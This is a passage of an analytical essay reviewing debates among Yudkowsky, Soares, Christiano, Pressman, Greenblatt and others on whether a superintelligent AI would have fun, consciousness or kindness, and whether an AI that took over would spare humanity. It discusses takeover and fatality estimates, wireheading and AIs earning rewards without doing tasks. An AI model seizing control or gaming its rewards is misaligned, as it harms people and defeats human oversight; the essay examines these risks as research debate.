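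Critics have also disputed whether interesting problems ever run out. In many games they seem to. One commenter said that beginners have few coherent strategies and good players have many, but that the number shrinks again as play approaches perfection. Computers have solved some chess endgames completely, and people often see no reason for the perfect moves except that they win. The opposing commenter answered that the universe probably has no single best strategy. Some classes of mathematical problem have no general method of solution, so an AI whose work depended on them would always have more to discover. The reply was that an AI can often work around such problems or ignore them. This seems right for most purposes. Making paperclips may raise endless questions, but the AI would keep working on them only as long as doing so increased the total number of paperclips.

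### Happiness and the titanium cubes

Pleasure and pain teach an animal which actions to repeat and which to avoid. A mind could also learn this by predicting the results of its plans, choosing the plan with the highest expected score, and correcting its predictions when a plan does worse than expected, without needing to feel disappointed. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats the best human players without enjoying its wins.

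Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that values only titanium cubes would turn down happiness because it would mean fewer cubes. This is their answer to people who expect a superintelligence to notice how pleasant happiness is and give itself some. Suppose the AI expects to make 1,000 cubes as it is, but only 700 if it rebuilt itself to want happiness as well, because it would then use 30% of its resources on happiness. It would stay as it is, because it judges the choice only by the number of cubes.

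The AI would accept happiness if that led to more cubes. With the remaining 70% of its resources, it would have to be about 43% more productive to make the same 1,000 cubes, so it would choose happiness only if the gain were larger than that. The example therefore shows that pleasantness gives a mind no reason to choose happiness unless it already cares about pleasant feelings, but it doesn't show that happiness is useless. To argue that, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a separate claim that pleasure and pain, which evolution built on top of old reflexes, are an inefficient way to run a mind. This is plausible for a mind that can already plan well.

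It is less clear whether a mind still in training would develop a capacity for fun and happiness because it is useful. Developers train today's reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, whose rewards already resemble a signal to "do that again." Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the resemblance but doubt that it will lead to a central system of pleasure and pain like the human one. They also think that an AI that did develop such a system might change it after reflecting on itself.

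The commenter who defended the paperclip maximizer's career thought happiness might be little more than a signal of this kind, which tracks progress towards a goal and influences the rest of the mind. A great many minds would be happy by that definition. Yudkowsky answered that people who believe this are making a factual mistake and would change their view if they knew what he knows about how minds work. As another commenter complained, he had given outsiders very little reason to believe he had such an insight, so they can't give his answer much weight.

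He also gave a better answer that anyone can check. People who don't understand what happiness or experience is tend to guess at simple definitions, and nearly every mind contains simple mechanisms that fit such definitions. If a definition implies that happiness is everywhere, it may have missed what people mean by happiness. This is a good reason to distrust the definition, but it doesn't settle how common happiness is.

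Even an AI that cared about feeling good might not care about anything else that humans associate with happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why it would make the feeling depend on discovering new things when it could feel good all the time. Happiness could therefore arise because it was useful and later occur without fun.

### Humour

Researchers disagree about what humour is for. It may reward people for noticing a mistaken assumption, signal that a scuffle is only play, or show that someone thinks quickly. An AI could serve the first two purposes without humour, by checking its assumptions systematically and stating plainly that it means no harm. No general problem seems to require a sense of humour. Yudkowsky and Soares think humour illustrates their point even more clearly than curiosity does. Rather than a solemn or coldly logical AI, they picture one that might have strange priorities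 that play a similar part in its thinking but that people would not find funny.

An AI is much more likely to get a human sense of humour from human writing than from humour being useful to it. A network that imitates people could develop a taste for jokes whether or not jokes are useful to it. An AI that learned mainly from rewards would not have this source.

### Consciousness

In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, so an entity is conscious if there is something it is like to be that entity. Nobody is sure what consciousness does for humans. It may help a brain combine information from different senses, monitor its own thinking or model other people, or it may be a side effect of something else that helps with these tasks.

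Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence won't need fun or happiness. In *Losing the Future*, another part of the supplement, they note that Deep Blue played chess well without them, and would not have become more efficient if it had run on pleasure and pain instead of the probability of winning. This is weak evidence about minds that have to understand the whole world, including themselves, but their historical argument is better. In the 2000s and 2010s, many enthusiasts insisted that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron, because nothing else was known to work. Developers then found a quicker way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when people come to understand a mental function, they nearly always discover other ways to perform it. They add that they don't understand the question well enough to answer it with any confidence.

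They also consider the possibility that the most efficient kind of deep reflection is naturally conscious. Consciousness would probably still be rare, because an AI that makes titanium cubes, or pursues a thousand strange goals, doesn't need deep reflection in most of the matter it controls. It might enclose the stars across ten thousand light years in shells that harvest their energy, without anyone there being happy.

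An AI that started out conscious might remove that trait when it redesigned itself, if consciousness served none of its goals and it did not value being conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the main reason to expect any particular feature of minds in the distant future is that some mind wants it there. This is convincing for features that use up resources. But if good thinking produced consciousness without using extra resources, an AI would have no reason to remove it, and consciousness could last even if no mind wanted it.

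### How a useful habit could become a want

These arguments mostly concern a finished superintelligence that can choose its own design. The case for convergence is stronger for earlier AIs, because training shapes them while they still have to explore to succeed.

Seeking novelty helps with almost any goal. One of Yudkowsky's critics argued that getting stuck is such a common fault in goal-seeking systems that engineers won't have to program boredom into their machines. A machine that searches efficiently will move on once it has exhausted the local opportunities. An article in Scientific American also mentions AI researchers who have argued that machines may need a boredom module to learn by themselves. The critic's example, however, was a gold-mining machine that would get bored with unprofitable scientific research and never with digging holes. That kind of boredom is sensible given the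 machine's goal, but it would leave the machine digging indefinitely.

Another critic objected that Yudkowsky's argument about boredom works only for an AI that gains power so quickly that it never has rivals. An AI with rivals would have to keep learning or lose, because other clever minds would keep changing its world. The critic noted that spiders, sea urchins and perhaps alligators live extremely monotonous lives, apparently without minding, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer when they have nothing to do. The animals that suffer tend to have large brains, long lives, few offspring and varied surroundings, which are the conditions that make learning worthwhile. The critic therefore thought it better to study how competition gives rise to curiosity, consciousness and affection, and to preserve the conditions under which it does so, than to write a list of human values into a machine.

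The animal evidence is suggestive but weak. The critic judged whether animals mind boredom largely by how much they move, but a spider may sit still because that is how it catches flies. The animals are also related, so they are not fully independent evidence, though octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from that of vertebrates, are also known to explore and play.

Competition doesn't reliably favour intelligence, either. It keeps minds learning only while the benefits of learning outweigh the drawbacks. Some parasites descended from relatives of jellyfish have lost their nervous systems altogether. This contradicts the critic's claim that intelligence never disappears from a line of animals once it has evolved, since the critic counted even very simple animals as intelligent. A commenter in another discussion pointed out that when computer programs compete for limited resources,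 the winner is often a very simple program that copies itself or attacks quickly.

A mind that has to explore throughout its training could come to want exploration for its own sake, as humans did, and might then protect that want like any other. This seriously challenges the premise that nothing makes an AI's wants more like human ones. Almost any training that produces a capable agent will reward exploring, so an AI must be far more likely to have some taste for novelty than if its wants were picked at random from everything a mind could want.

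The argument from usefulness makes it likely that an AI would be interested in novelty, but not that humans would share that interest. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are content as long as the pixels in their video game change shade, so they spend their lives doing what a human would call the same thing. He also imagines aliens who get bored more easily than humans and never play one game long enough to get good at it. An AI could fall anywhere between them, or outside that range. If exploring was rewarded in training because it led to higher scores, the AI might end up liking the rise in the score and not care about the new experience.

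### Pressman's estimates for AI successors

John David Pressman, who writes about the psychology of language models, argued in 2025 that AIs would probably become more like humans on the way to general intelligence. He considered AIs that had replaced humanity and asked whether they would meet Yudkowsky's description of a good future, "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". He divided the question into parts and gave each a rough probability:

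| Question about AI successors | Pressman's estimate |
|---|---|
| Would they be conscious? | 80% |
| Would there be separate minds to care about? | 90% |
| Would they care about each other, if they wanted fun? | 99% |
| Would they get bored? | 90% |
| Would they avoid wireheading? | 80% |
| Would they keep actively learning? | 90% |

Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was supposed to reward. Multiplying the estimates gives 46%, which Pressman lowered to about a third because his list leaves things out. He gave even odds that the AIs would feel they had free will, but he left this estimate out of the calculation because he doubted that a valuable future requires it.

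His estimate for consciousness depends on how developers build the AI. He expects a powerful system to combine a neural network with a search program that looks through possible plans. He thinks any consciousness would be in the network, so a system that relies more on search would probably be less conscious. Language models can answer questions about their own earlier intentions, which he takes as a sign of self-awareness, but he isn't sure that they feel anything.

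Pressman bases his estimate for boredom on a familiar fault in systems that predict the next word. Each time such a system repeats itself, another repetition becomes more likely, until the system is stuck on a single word. A working agent needs some way to break these loops, and he thinks human boredom can almost be described as loop prevention over several timescales.

On wireheading, he notes that AIs already find ways to earn rewards without doing the task. Because this problem turns up early and often, he expects developers will have to solve it before they can build reliable general agents. On learning, he points to successful agents, including one that Nvidia built to play Minecraft, that work through increasingly hard challenges.

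These are good reasons to expect useful traits, but the traits fall well short of fun. A mechanism that stops an AI from repeating a word needn't stop it from making the same cube over and over. One commenter described a paperclip maximizer that is self-aware, consists of many cooperating parts, breaks out of loops, keeps learning and makes real paperclips. It has most of what Pressman asks for but still fills the universe with paperclips. Pressman accepts that people wouldn't value some kinds of boredom. Another commenter thought that his estimate for consciousness might hold at the start of the takeoff, when AI abilities begin to grow very fast, but that a superintelligence that didn't value its own consciousness would later get rid of it.

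Commenters also questioned his multiplication of the estimates, which works only if the traits are independent or if each estimate assumes that the AIs have the other traits. If minds with one of these traits usually have the rest, the chance that the AIs have all of them could be well above 46%.

Pressman also multiplied the chances that the AIs would lack each trait, and got a 4 in 10 million chance of a future that keeps nothing of value. But his 1% chance that they wouldn't care about each other applied only to AIs that wanted fun. If there is only one mind, that chance is 100%, which raises the result to 4 in 100,000. For someone who accepts the fragility of value, the relevant chance is that at least one essential trait is missing, which is 54% on Pressman's estimates.

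### Different odds for sentience and for fun

In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that if they had to make up a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50%, and the chance that it cares about happy conscious experience lower still. But they wouldn't be shocked if it did. Pleasure and consciousness could be part of crude solutions to problems that every mind faces, so gradient descent might find them, whereas humour is much more peculiar. They also imagine a future language model that uses strange new methods to build its successor and accidentally makes one that values both consciousness and happiness.

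*Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* is far more pessimistic about fun, calling it "vanishingly unlikely" that an AI would care about having any.

Pressman gives an 80% chance that AI successors would *be* conscious, while Yudkowsky and Soares estimate the chance that a superintelligence would *care* about consciousness. Someone could accept both numbers, since an AI might have experiences and place no value on them. The disagreement about fun is harder to reconcile. Pressman's estimates for boredom, wireheading and learning multiply to about 65%, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider fun vanishingly unlikely. Part of the gap arises because Pressman includes any working form of boredom, while Yudkowsky and Soares have the human form in mind.

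Their concession weakens the general conclusion of the counting argument, because someone who gives a 30% chance that an AI will care about consciousness can't also say that it will almost certainly share no human values. They can still expect a bleak future, because an AI could want consciousness to exist without wanting conscious lives to go well, and a happy life can still be monotonous.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that the AI cares about consciousness, a 15% chance that it cares about happy consciousness, and a 1% chance that it cares about happy lives with the variety humans want. The 15% is the relevant figure for someone who would be content with happy minds living repetitive lives, and the 1% is for someone who shares Yudkowsky's idea of fun. If the AI has 200 independent wants, the 30% figure implies that each want has about a 1 in 560 chance of being a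 concern for consciousness, and the 1% figure implies about a 1 in 20,000 chance per want for the full package. If the chance per want for consciousness is anywhere near 1 in 560, the number of wants substantially affects how likely an AI is to care about consciousness, but it would hardly matter if the chance were one in a billion.

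## Whether an AI would come to care about other minds

An AI with no interest in fun could still let people have it if it cared a little about the people who already exist and what they want. They could have fun while the AI filled the rest of the universe with symmetrical tiles. Care, like curiosity, is useful to the creatures that have it, so training might produce it in a similar way. Soares considered how care arose in humans and concluded that an AI would probably end up without it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, considered much the same history and found Soares and Yudkowsky far too confident.

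### How people came to care

Genes spread through relatives as well as through children. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

r × B > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related (a half for a full sister, an eighth for a first cousin). Giving up one child so that a sister can raise three more passes the test, because half of three is more than one, but doing the same for a first cousin fails, because an eighth of three is less than one.

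Helping people outside the family can benefit the helper if they return the favour. If the giver loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 3, and a returned favour is just as valuable, the giver benefits on average when the chance of getting one back is above one in three. People also watch how others treat their friends and choose partners accordingly. They are fairly good at spotting someone who wants a deal but doesn't care about them. Soares grants that sociopaths have never taken over the human population, which is some evidence that real concern did better than imitating it.

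Empathy probably has a different origin. Soares thinks it plausible that people predict each other with the same mental machinery they use to keep track of themselves. A brain that already has a model of itself can save effort by reusing it for others. If people do this, imagining another person's pain makes them feel some pain themselves.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, expresses the outcome as a utility function:

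U = 1 × own happiness + 0.5 × first child's + 0.5 × second child's + 0.5 × brother's + 0.3 × spouse's + 0.1 × best friend's

Suppose this person can give up 1 unit of happiness to give someone else 3. Doing so for the brother raises U by 0.5, but doing so for the spouse lowers it by 0.1 and for the friend by 0.7. Unlike the terms for relatives, the terms for the spouse and the friend depend on how they behave, and can turn negative after a betrayal, which Tomasik connects with the number of murders between former lovers. He adds that people also have terms for their tribe and for things like justice and knowledge. Such a person would refuse to enter a machine that made them believe their family was thriving, because their real family would have to manage without them.

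Nobody chose these terms, but they are far from random. A biologist who knew how human ancestors lived could have predicted most of them and roughly ranked them by size. Counting everything a mind could want would therefore have been a very poor way to estimate the chance that humans love their brothers.

The same function is also discouraging because every term with a number is for someone who shares the helper's genes or can return a favour. A superintelligence would have no relatives in Hamilton's sense, and it wouldn't need favours from people for long. But people also care about stray dogs and strangers they will never meet, which selection for helping relatives and partners doesn't obviously require. Soares and Christiano mostly disagree about how common this extra care would be in other minds.

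### Why Soares thinks niceness is a human peculiarity

Some people hope that a young AI trained among other agents, rewarded for treating them well and penalized for wronging them, would come to value kindness for its own sake. One commenter thought that training AIs together in settings that reward cooperation could be enough to give them some concern for others.

Soares objects that kindness is only one way to earn trust. An agent could also build a long record of honest dealing, let others inspect its thinking, or merge with its allies into a single agent. Humans couldn't do the last two. As with curiosity, though, training might produce kindness before the substitutes.

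Even if an AI did adopt some of its partners' goals, it could do so in many ways. Soares asks how much of the other's goals it would adopt, how long its patience would last, which sorts of cheating would bother it, how it would protect itself from exploiters, and what would turn tolerance into friendship. Human evolution settled these questions in a particular way. An AI that settled them differently might seem nice until a trigger nobody had thought to watch for changed its behavior, much as power corrupts people.

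How much this matters depends on how wide a range of answers people could live with. If there were five such questions and people could live with three in ten of the possible answers to each, only about 0.2% of the combinations would be tolerable. With eight in ten, about 33% would be. Humans get along with dogs and with people from very different cultures, whose values differ on some of these questions, but none of them has had the power of a superintelligence.

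Soares also doubts that an AI would develop empathy the way people did. Different parts of its network might do the jobs that pain does in a human, and its model of a person might have little in common with its model of itself. Imagining someone in pain would then have no particular effect on it. He says that expecting otherwise is like knowing only about animals and assuming that any powerful vehicle would be tasty if cooked for long enough. This argument is strongest for an AI that learns mainly from rewards. A network that learns to write as thousands of different people is more likely to represent itself and others in the same terms, though nobody has shown that this makes it care about them.

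His last objection is that an AI might discard its kindness when it resolves its conflicting drives. It might be kind when it thinks about a particular person but ruthless when it thinks about game theory in the abstract, then decide that the game theory was right and remove the kindness. Or it might notice that it is kind only when there is a smiling face in front of its camera. A human who noticed this might conclude that distant people matter too, but the AI could equally conclude that nearby people don't. Soares also gives a human example in which reflection favors the kinder impulse. Someone enjoys sneering at a rival group but has a slight doubt about it, and after some thought sides with the doubt, although the pleasure was always much stronger. So the strength of a drive before reflection is a poor guide to whether it will last.

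Later, in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares addressed people who think it is narrow-minded to want AIs to share human values. He wants everyone, including alien minds, to get what they enjoy, and he doesn't mind whether an AI likes vanilla ice cream. But he argues that this wish is itself something humans happen to have, and that wishing an alien ant queen well won't make her wish people well in return.

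### What Christiano means by kindness

Christiano accepts that last point, but he objects to the impression he gets from Soares's parables and from Yudkowsky that an AI would care so little about people that it would just use them for their atoms.

He uses "kindness" in a narrow sense. An agent is kind if it wants to help weak agents, whichever ones happen to exist, get what they themselves want, and its degree of kindness is the share of its resources it would spend on this. Soares calls the same thing "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word suggests too much.

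Kindness in Christiano's sense is quite different from wanting a universe full of flourishing. An AI that wanted as many happy minds as possible would have no such kindness, and might clear away eight billion people to make room for happier ones. An AI that was kind with a trillionth of its resources might look after those people and turn everything else into tiles. The definition also doesn't mention consciousness, so it doesn't depend on the AI having any particular view about who is sentient.

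Christiano is interested only in very small amounts of kindness, because he guesses that sparing people would reduce an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He thinks humans would collectively devote far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents. He reads Soares and Yudkowsky as giving about a 90% chance that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. He finds it striking that they are so sure AIs would be a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

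He also thinks that an AI with many messy, loosely correlated wants is more likely to be kind, which is the hope about hundreds of terms again. His other argument doesn't depend on the number of wants. Training hardly penalises such a tiny amount of kindness, so whether an AI has it depends on quirks of how networks learn, and nobody knows those well enough to be confident that the answer is zero. (Training wouldn't do much to protect such a small amount either.)

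### One example of a kind mind

Christiano counts human kindness as evidence that other minds might be kind. A common objection is that people single out a trait because they have it, then assume it is widespread. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake in the case of art, since people only ask whether AIs will like art because they like it themselves. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, even if the species wasn't kind itself, so humans didn't choose this question to suit their own character. This seems right, but humans are only one example, a social animal that evolved, and their kindness is stronger evidence about other evolved species than about machines.

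Yudkowsky has listed roughly ten features of human history that he thinks led to kindness. Human ancestors traded favours but weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship explicitly. They mostly lived among allies, and they used empathy to predict each other. He also lists religion and the belief that morality is an objective fact. By the time humans could reason their way out of being kind, evolution had little time left to remove kindness. As Christiano understands the argument, Yudkowsky gives evolved aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice, and AIs trained by current methods about zero.

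Christiano thinks the long list supports the opposite conclusion. If many separate things made humans kinder, other minds will probably have some of them too, or have different ones that nobody has thought of. Suppose there are ten possible causes, and another kind of mind has a 20% chance of having each, independently. If any one of them is enough for a trace of kindness, the chance of a trace is

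1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

If a mind needs all ten causes, the chance is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the causes add up or have to work together. Christiano says the items on Yudkowsky's list look as if they add up. People without any religion are kind to animals, which suggests that religion, at least, isn't necessary. But all ten causes could depend on something deeper, such as a shared way of modelling oneself and others, and in an AI without that, the other causes would have no effect.

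Training could also lead AIs to care about other minds. Developers train them to imitate people, who are often kind, and being kind to humans is a very good strategy in training. Yudkowsky expects this to produce some other preference instead of kindness, much as evolution gave humans a taste for ice cream. Christiano finds this inconsistent, since weaker pressures made humans kind even to creatures their ancestors had no reason to help. He would accept a chance of around 50% or somewhat lower that an AI is kind, but he thinks a figure near zero is absurd.

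Christiano was persuaded by one reason to doubt that an AI would end up kind. Evolution shaped human kindness while humans were still fairly dim, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever, so training has time to remove any kindness that gets in the way. He thinks this argument holds only if kindness is a disadvantage in the training tasks. Chat training mostly rewards kindness, but long tasks against competitors might not, and Byrnes expects such tasks to shape future systems.

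One commenter who changed their mind about aliens after reading Christiano still gave a 90% chance that AIs would have no kindness at all. They argued that understanding kindness isn't the same as valuing it, and that current systems provide little evidence either way. Another commenter pointed out that humans range from saints to mass murderers, so an AI that learned from all of them might behave like anyone in that range, depending on the circumstances.

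### Help that the helped would recognise

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. His main objection is that the AI could try to satisfy them in many wrong ways. It might grant wishes, and only the most careful people would come out alive and well. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it might not let the baby grow up.

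Soares would like an AI to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which Yudkowsky calls their coherent extrapolated volition. The AI could work out what that was but might care about something else, such as what people say they want or what their behaviour suggests they want. Soares thinks the version people would need is a small part of the range of things the AI might care about.

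He doesn't think even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If humans met a young alien species, he expects they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of simply giving it what it wanted. He also says he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An agent might not spend even a trillionth of its resources on something if it could spend them on something slightly better.

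Christiano replies that when ordinary people find their help is unwelcome, they try a different kind of help. He imagines the weaker species debating whether the approaching humans will murder them all. One says the humans have little to gain from that and seem to care a tiny bit, so perhaps they'll leave everyone alone. Another says the humans will impose a transformation as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first prediction is more plausible, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually also respect their autonomy. An AI wouldn't need a complete theory of what people would want on reflection to avoid killing them.

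Soares answers that the recipients might never object. They could welcome each gift and still end up somewhere they would have hated at the start, like a teenager with the power to make a foolish philosophy permanent. This is a real danger when a careless benefactor gives someone great power. But another participant asked why a benefactor worried about this wouldn't just leave the aliens alone. Someone who cares what another person wants can also care how that person would like to develop. An AI that did nothing except keep Earth habitable would avoid most of Soares's examples, but concern can take many forms, and nothing guarantees that an AI's concern would lead it to leave others alone.

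The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with unchosen goals would keep people around and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought that some sort of concern for existing agents might be a common enough result of random drives to give such outcomes at least a 1 in 1,000 chance.

### Caring about minds that happen to exist

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thinks that even if an AI started out kind, its kindness would not last once it reflected on it. Existing people are a tiny fraction of the people who could exist, and a mind that thought about kindness for long enough might see no reason to favour them over others who would be better objects of its concern. He suspects he might reach this conclusion himself. He expects that an AI that cared about something human-like would prefer an exaggerated ideal of a human. For a language model, this might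 be a process even better than people at producing internet text.

Habryka compares the change to losing belief in gods. People stopped worrying about what the gods wanted because they came to think that "god" was a poor description of anything real, not because they decided to be cruel to the gods. A superintelligence might find "agent", "preference" and "existing" just as confused.

A commenter who loathes factory farming showed how easily someone can care about animals' suffering without caring whether the animals exist. The commenter likes chickens and would give up a great deal to spare them suffering, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens.

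Christiano takes Habryka to be making a prediction about humans as much as about AIs, and he doesn't believe it. He doubts that people who had plenty of time to think would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing beings to make better ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, distinguished between ending beings who would consent to it and ending those who wouldn't. On reflection, he might agree to end copies of himself to free resources for something better, because he would consent to that, but he would still want to keep people alive who don't want to die. The possibility of better beings doesn't satisfy a concern for what particular beings want, just as meeting a more charming child doesn't satisfy a parent's concern for their own.

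Someone else in the discussion objected that an AI that cared even slightly would protect its goals by foreseeing where its reflection might lead and steering away from results that horrified it. Habryka said that he didn't expect the process to horrify the AI. Some people reason their way to the view that only pleasure matters and are content with it, though he finds their reasoning horrifying. An AI would have no reason to steer away if each step seemed to it like a better understanding of kindness.

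Both accounts fit some people, since some abandon a particular loyalty for an abstract principle, and others drop the principle when following it would mean abandoning a friend. One commenter argued that people care for their friends as well as they do because, over many generations, those who received bad care complained and sometimes had the power to insist on something better. Animals can't do this, and people treat them much worse. An AI's care might lack this pressure too, because the AI would be reflecting on its kindness after humans had lost most of their power to object.

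### Spite, competition and the takeover itself

An AI that is slightly kind might have other small human-like wants too. Another participant asked why an AI that put a trillionth of its concern into kindness wouldn't also put a trillionth into watching enemies suffer or having power over others. Christiano answered that training gives an AI much less reason to develop spite than evolution gave humans. The participant suggested that spite could come from training AIs to compete or from trying to teach them justice. A larger concern can also outweigh a small one. Humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but they spend far more on meat, eggs and cheese.

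Competition is a separate threat to any care AIs have for people. If many AIs build successors and fight over resources, those that use any of their resources to help people may lose ground to those that don't. A small amount of care would then last only if the AIs learned to make binding agreements early, or if one of them got so far ahead that it had no rivals. A patient AI could also wait to help people until the competition was over, though people would have to survive until then.

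Even allowing for some kindness, Christiano gives about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, and he calls takeover an irreversible decision that would probably be a mistake even if it killed far fewer. His estimate includes wars during the takeover, AIs that care a bit about humans but fail to coordinate, and AIs whose preferences about humans are incompatible with human survival. He also thinks that bargains with other civilisations, including ones an AI never meets but whose choices it can predict, matter more than any care the AI itself has for humans. He objected to people who share his alarm claiming near-certain death, because he considered the claim wrong and thought it did little to strengthen the case for caution.

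### Where the disagreement stands

Yudkowsky and Soares's view had hardly changed by 2025. A central point in *Resources for Chapter 5*, the index to one part of their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that an AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". In another part of the supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they don't claim complete certainty but say it is overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone.

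Greenblatt puts numbers on the opposing view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He gives roughly an 85% chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. For example, an AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, or might never act on such a minor priority. Combining these estimates gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction.

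His 85% includes AIs that spare people only because someone else would give them something in return, so it does not estimate how likely an AI is to care about people. A reader of the Redwood Research notes who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10% to 15%, and the chance that it would come from preferences learned in training at about 1%. The reader imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for a star that humans use as they like, and gains 1,000 for a star that it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from using eight million stars, so it would go to some trouble to avoid that. But it would never give people a star, because it would gain a hundred times more points by using the star itself. The reader thought an AI with some human-related goal was much more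 likely to run crude simulations of people who praised its work all day.

For Christiano's kind of care to help people, an AI must have some concern for existing weaker beings, the concern must take a form those beings could accept, and it must last while the AI redesigns itself. In an invented example, someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 51% overall, while someone who gives them 20%, 5% and 10% gets 0.1%. If experiments persuaded the second person to raise the 20% to 80%, the total would rise only to 0.4%. Soares changed his mind mostly in this way. He came to think that crude concern for existing beings might be fairly common, but still doubted that an AI with such concern would treat them well. Persuading him would require evidence about the form an AI's concern takes when people can no longer correct the AI, and about whether that concern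 lasts.

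## Whether one good term would be enough

Suppose that an AI with 200 uncontrolled terms has taken over and that one of them, against the odds, concerns flourishing. The AI must now decide what to do with every galaxy it can reach. I'll assume there are a billion, which is a convenient number and probably a low one. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, gives a figure of about 4 billion. The philosopher William MacAskill gives 20 billion in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research group Forethought.

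How many galaxies the AI would devote to one term out of 200 depends on how its score grows as it gets more of each thing. The share may not be one galaxy in 200, which would be five million galaxies.

### Sharing out a billion galaxies

In the simplest case, returns are linear, so the thousandth galaxy of tiles adds as much to the AI's score as the first. Suppose a galaxy of symmetrical tiles adds 5 points and a galaxy of flourishing civilisations adds 4.9. The AI gains 0.1 points for each galaxy it switches from civilisations to tiles, so it switches all of them. Flourishing gets nothing, although the AI values it almost as much as tiles. If nobody can say which of the 200 terms yields the most per galaxy, flourishing has a 1 in 200 chance of getting everything. The average is five million galaxies, but anyone who wants people to survive should much prefer a guaranteed five million to a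 1 in 200 chance of a billion.

Returns diminish when each extra galaxy adds less than the one before, as an extra loaf of bread does for someone with a full larder. Suppose that a term with weight w adds w × ln(x) to the score when it has x galaxies. One more galaxy then adds about w/x. The AI can raise its score by moving galaxies to any term for which this figure is higher, so it stops only when w/x is the same for every term. Each term's galaxies are then proportional to its weight:

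x = (w / sum of all the weights) × 1 billion

If each term adds w × √x instead, one more galaxy adds about w / (2√x), and making that equal everywhere gives shares proportional to the squares of the weights. Weak terms do worse under this rule:

| Returns | Flourishing weighs as much as each other term | Flourishing weighs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Everything or nothing | Nothing |
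| Square root | 5 million galaxies | About 50,000 galaxies |
| Logarithmic | 5 million galaxies | About 500,000 galaxies |

A curve closer to a straight line leaves a low-weight term with even less. If the score grows as x to the power 0.9, each term's share is proportional to the tenth power of its weight, and a term with a tenth of the others' weight gets one part in two trillion. That would still be about 50 million stars, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy.

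The logarithm flatters weak terms, though, because it makes having none of something infinitely bad. With ln(1 + x), which removes that feature, the AI would give nothing to a term that weighed less than about a five-millionth as much as each of the others. (Christiano's trillionth avoids this problem only because he defines kindness by the share of resources an AI actually spends.)

Nobody knows which curve an AI's wants would follow, and different wants could follow different curves. For example, if tiles add a flat 5 points per galaxy and flourishing across x galaxies adds ln(x) points, the AI gives flourishing only a fifth of a galaxy, however many galaxies it has, because any further space adds more points when used for tiles.

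Diminishing returns can also disappear in practice. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill show this for moral views on which the value of the whole universe levels off as good things are added. The universe beyond our reach is probably so large that whatever happens within reach barely changes the total, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. The same would be true of an AI's term for flourishing if that term counted flourishing wherever it occurred. But if aliens had already filled a little over five million galaxies with flourishing lives, an AI with 200 equal logarithmic terms would add none of its own, because it would gain more by making tiles, which would be scarcer.

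A galaxy could also serve two terms at once, because people could live in symmetrical cities. Suppose that a galaxy of bare tiles scores 5 for symmetry, and that building cities instead loses a tenth of the symmetry but adds 0.9 points of flourishing. The inhabited galaxy scores 5.4, so the AI would build cities everywhere, even with linear returns. If the cities lost a fifth of the symmetry, the total would be 4.9 and the AI would build none. A minor term can therefore decide the outcome when the options score nearly the same on the major terms. For example, the puppets in Soares's parable already move and talk, so a slight liking for consciousness might lead the AI to make them conscious if that hardly reduced the number of shows.

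Even this lucky outcome would be repetitive. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if each parcel of resources contributes to total value independently, there is probably one best way to arrange a parcel, and the best future copies it as often as possible. The same reasoning applies to the AI, so the people in its symmetrical cities might all live in copies of the same city.

### Half a billionth of the Sun's light

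The best-known argument from smallness concerns one planet. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky set out to refute the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that catches all its light. To spare Earth, it would have to leave a hole. Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives this fraction of the Sun's output:

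(6,400 / (2 × 150,000,000))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

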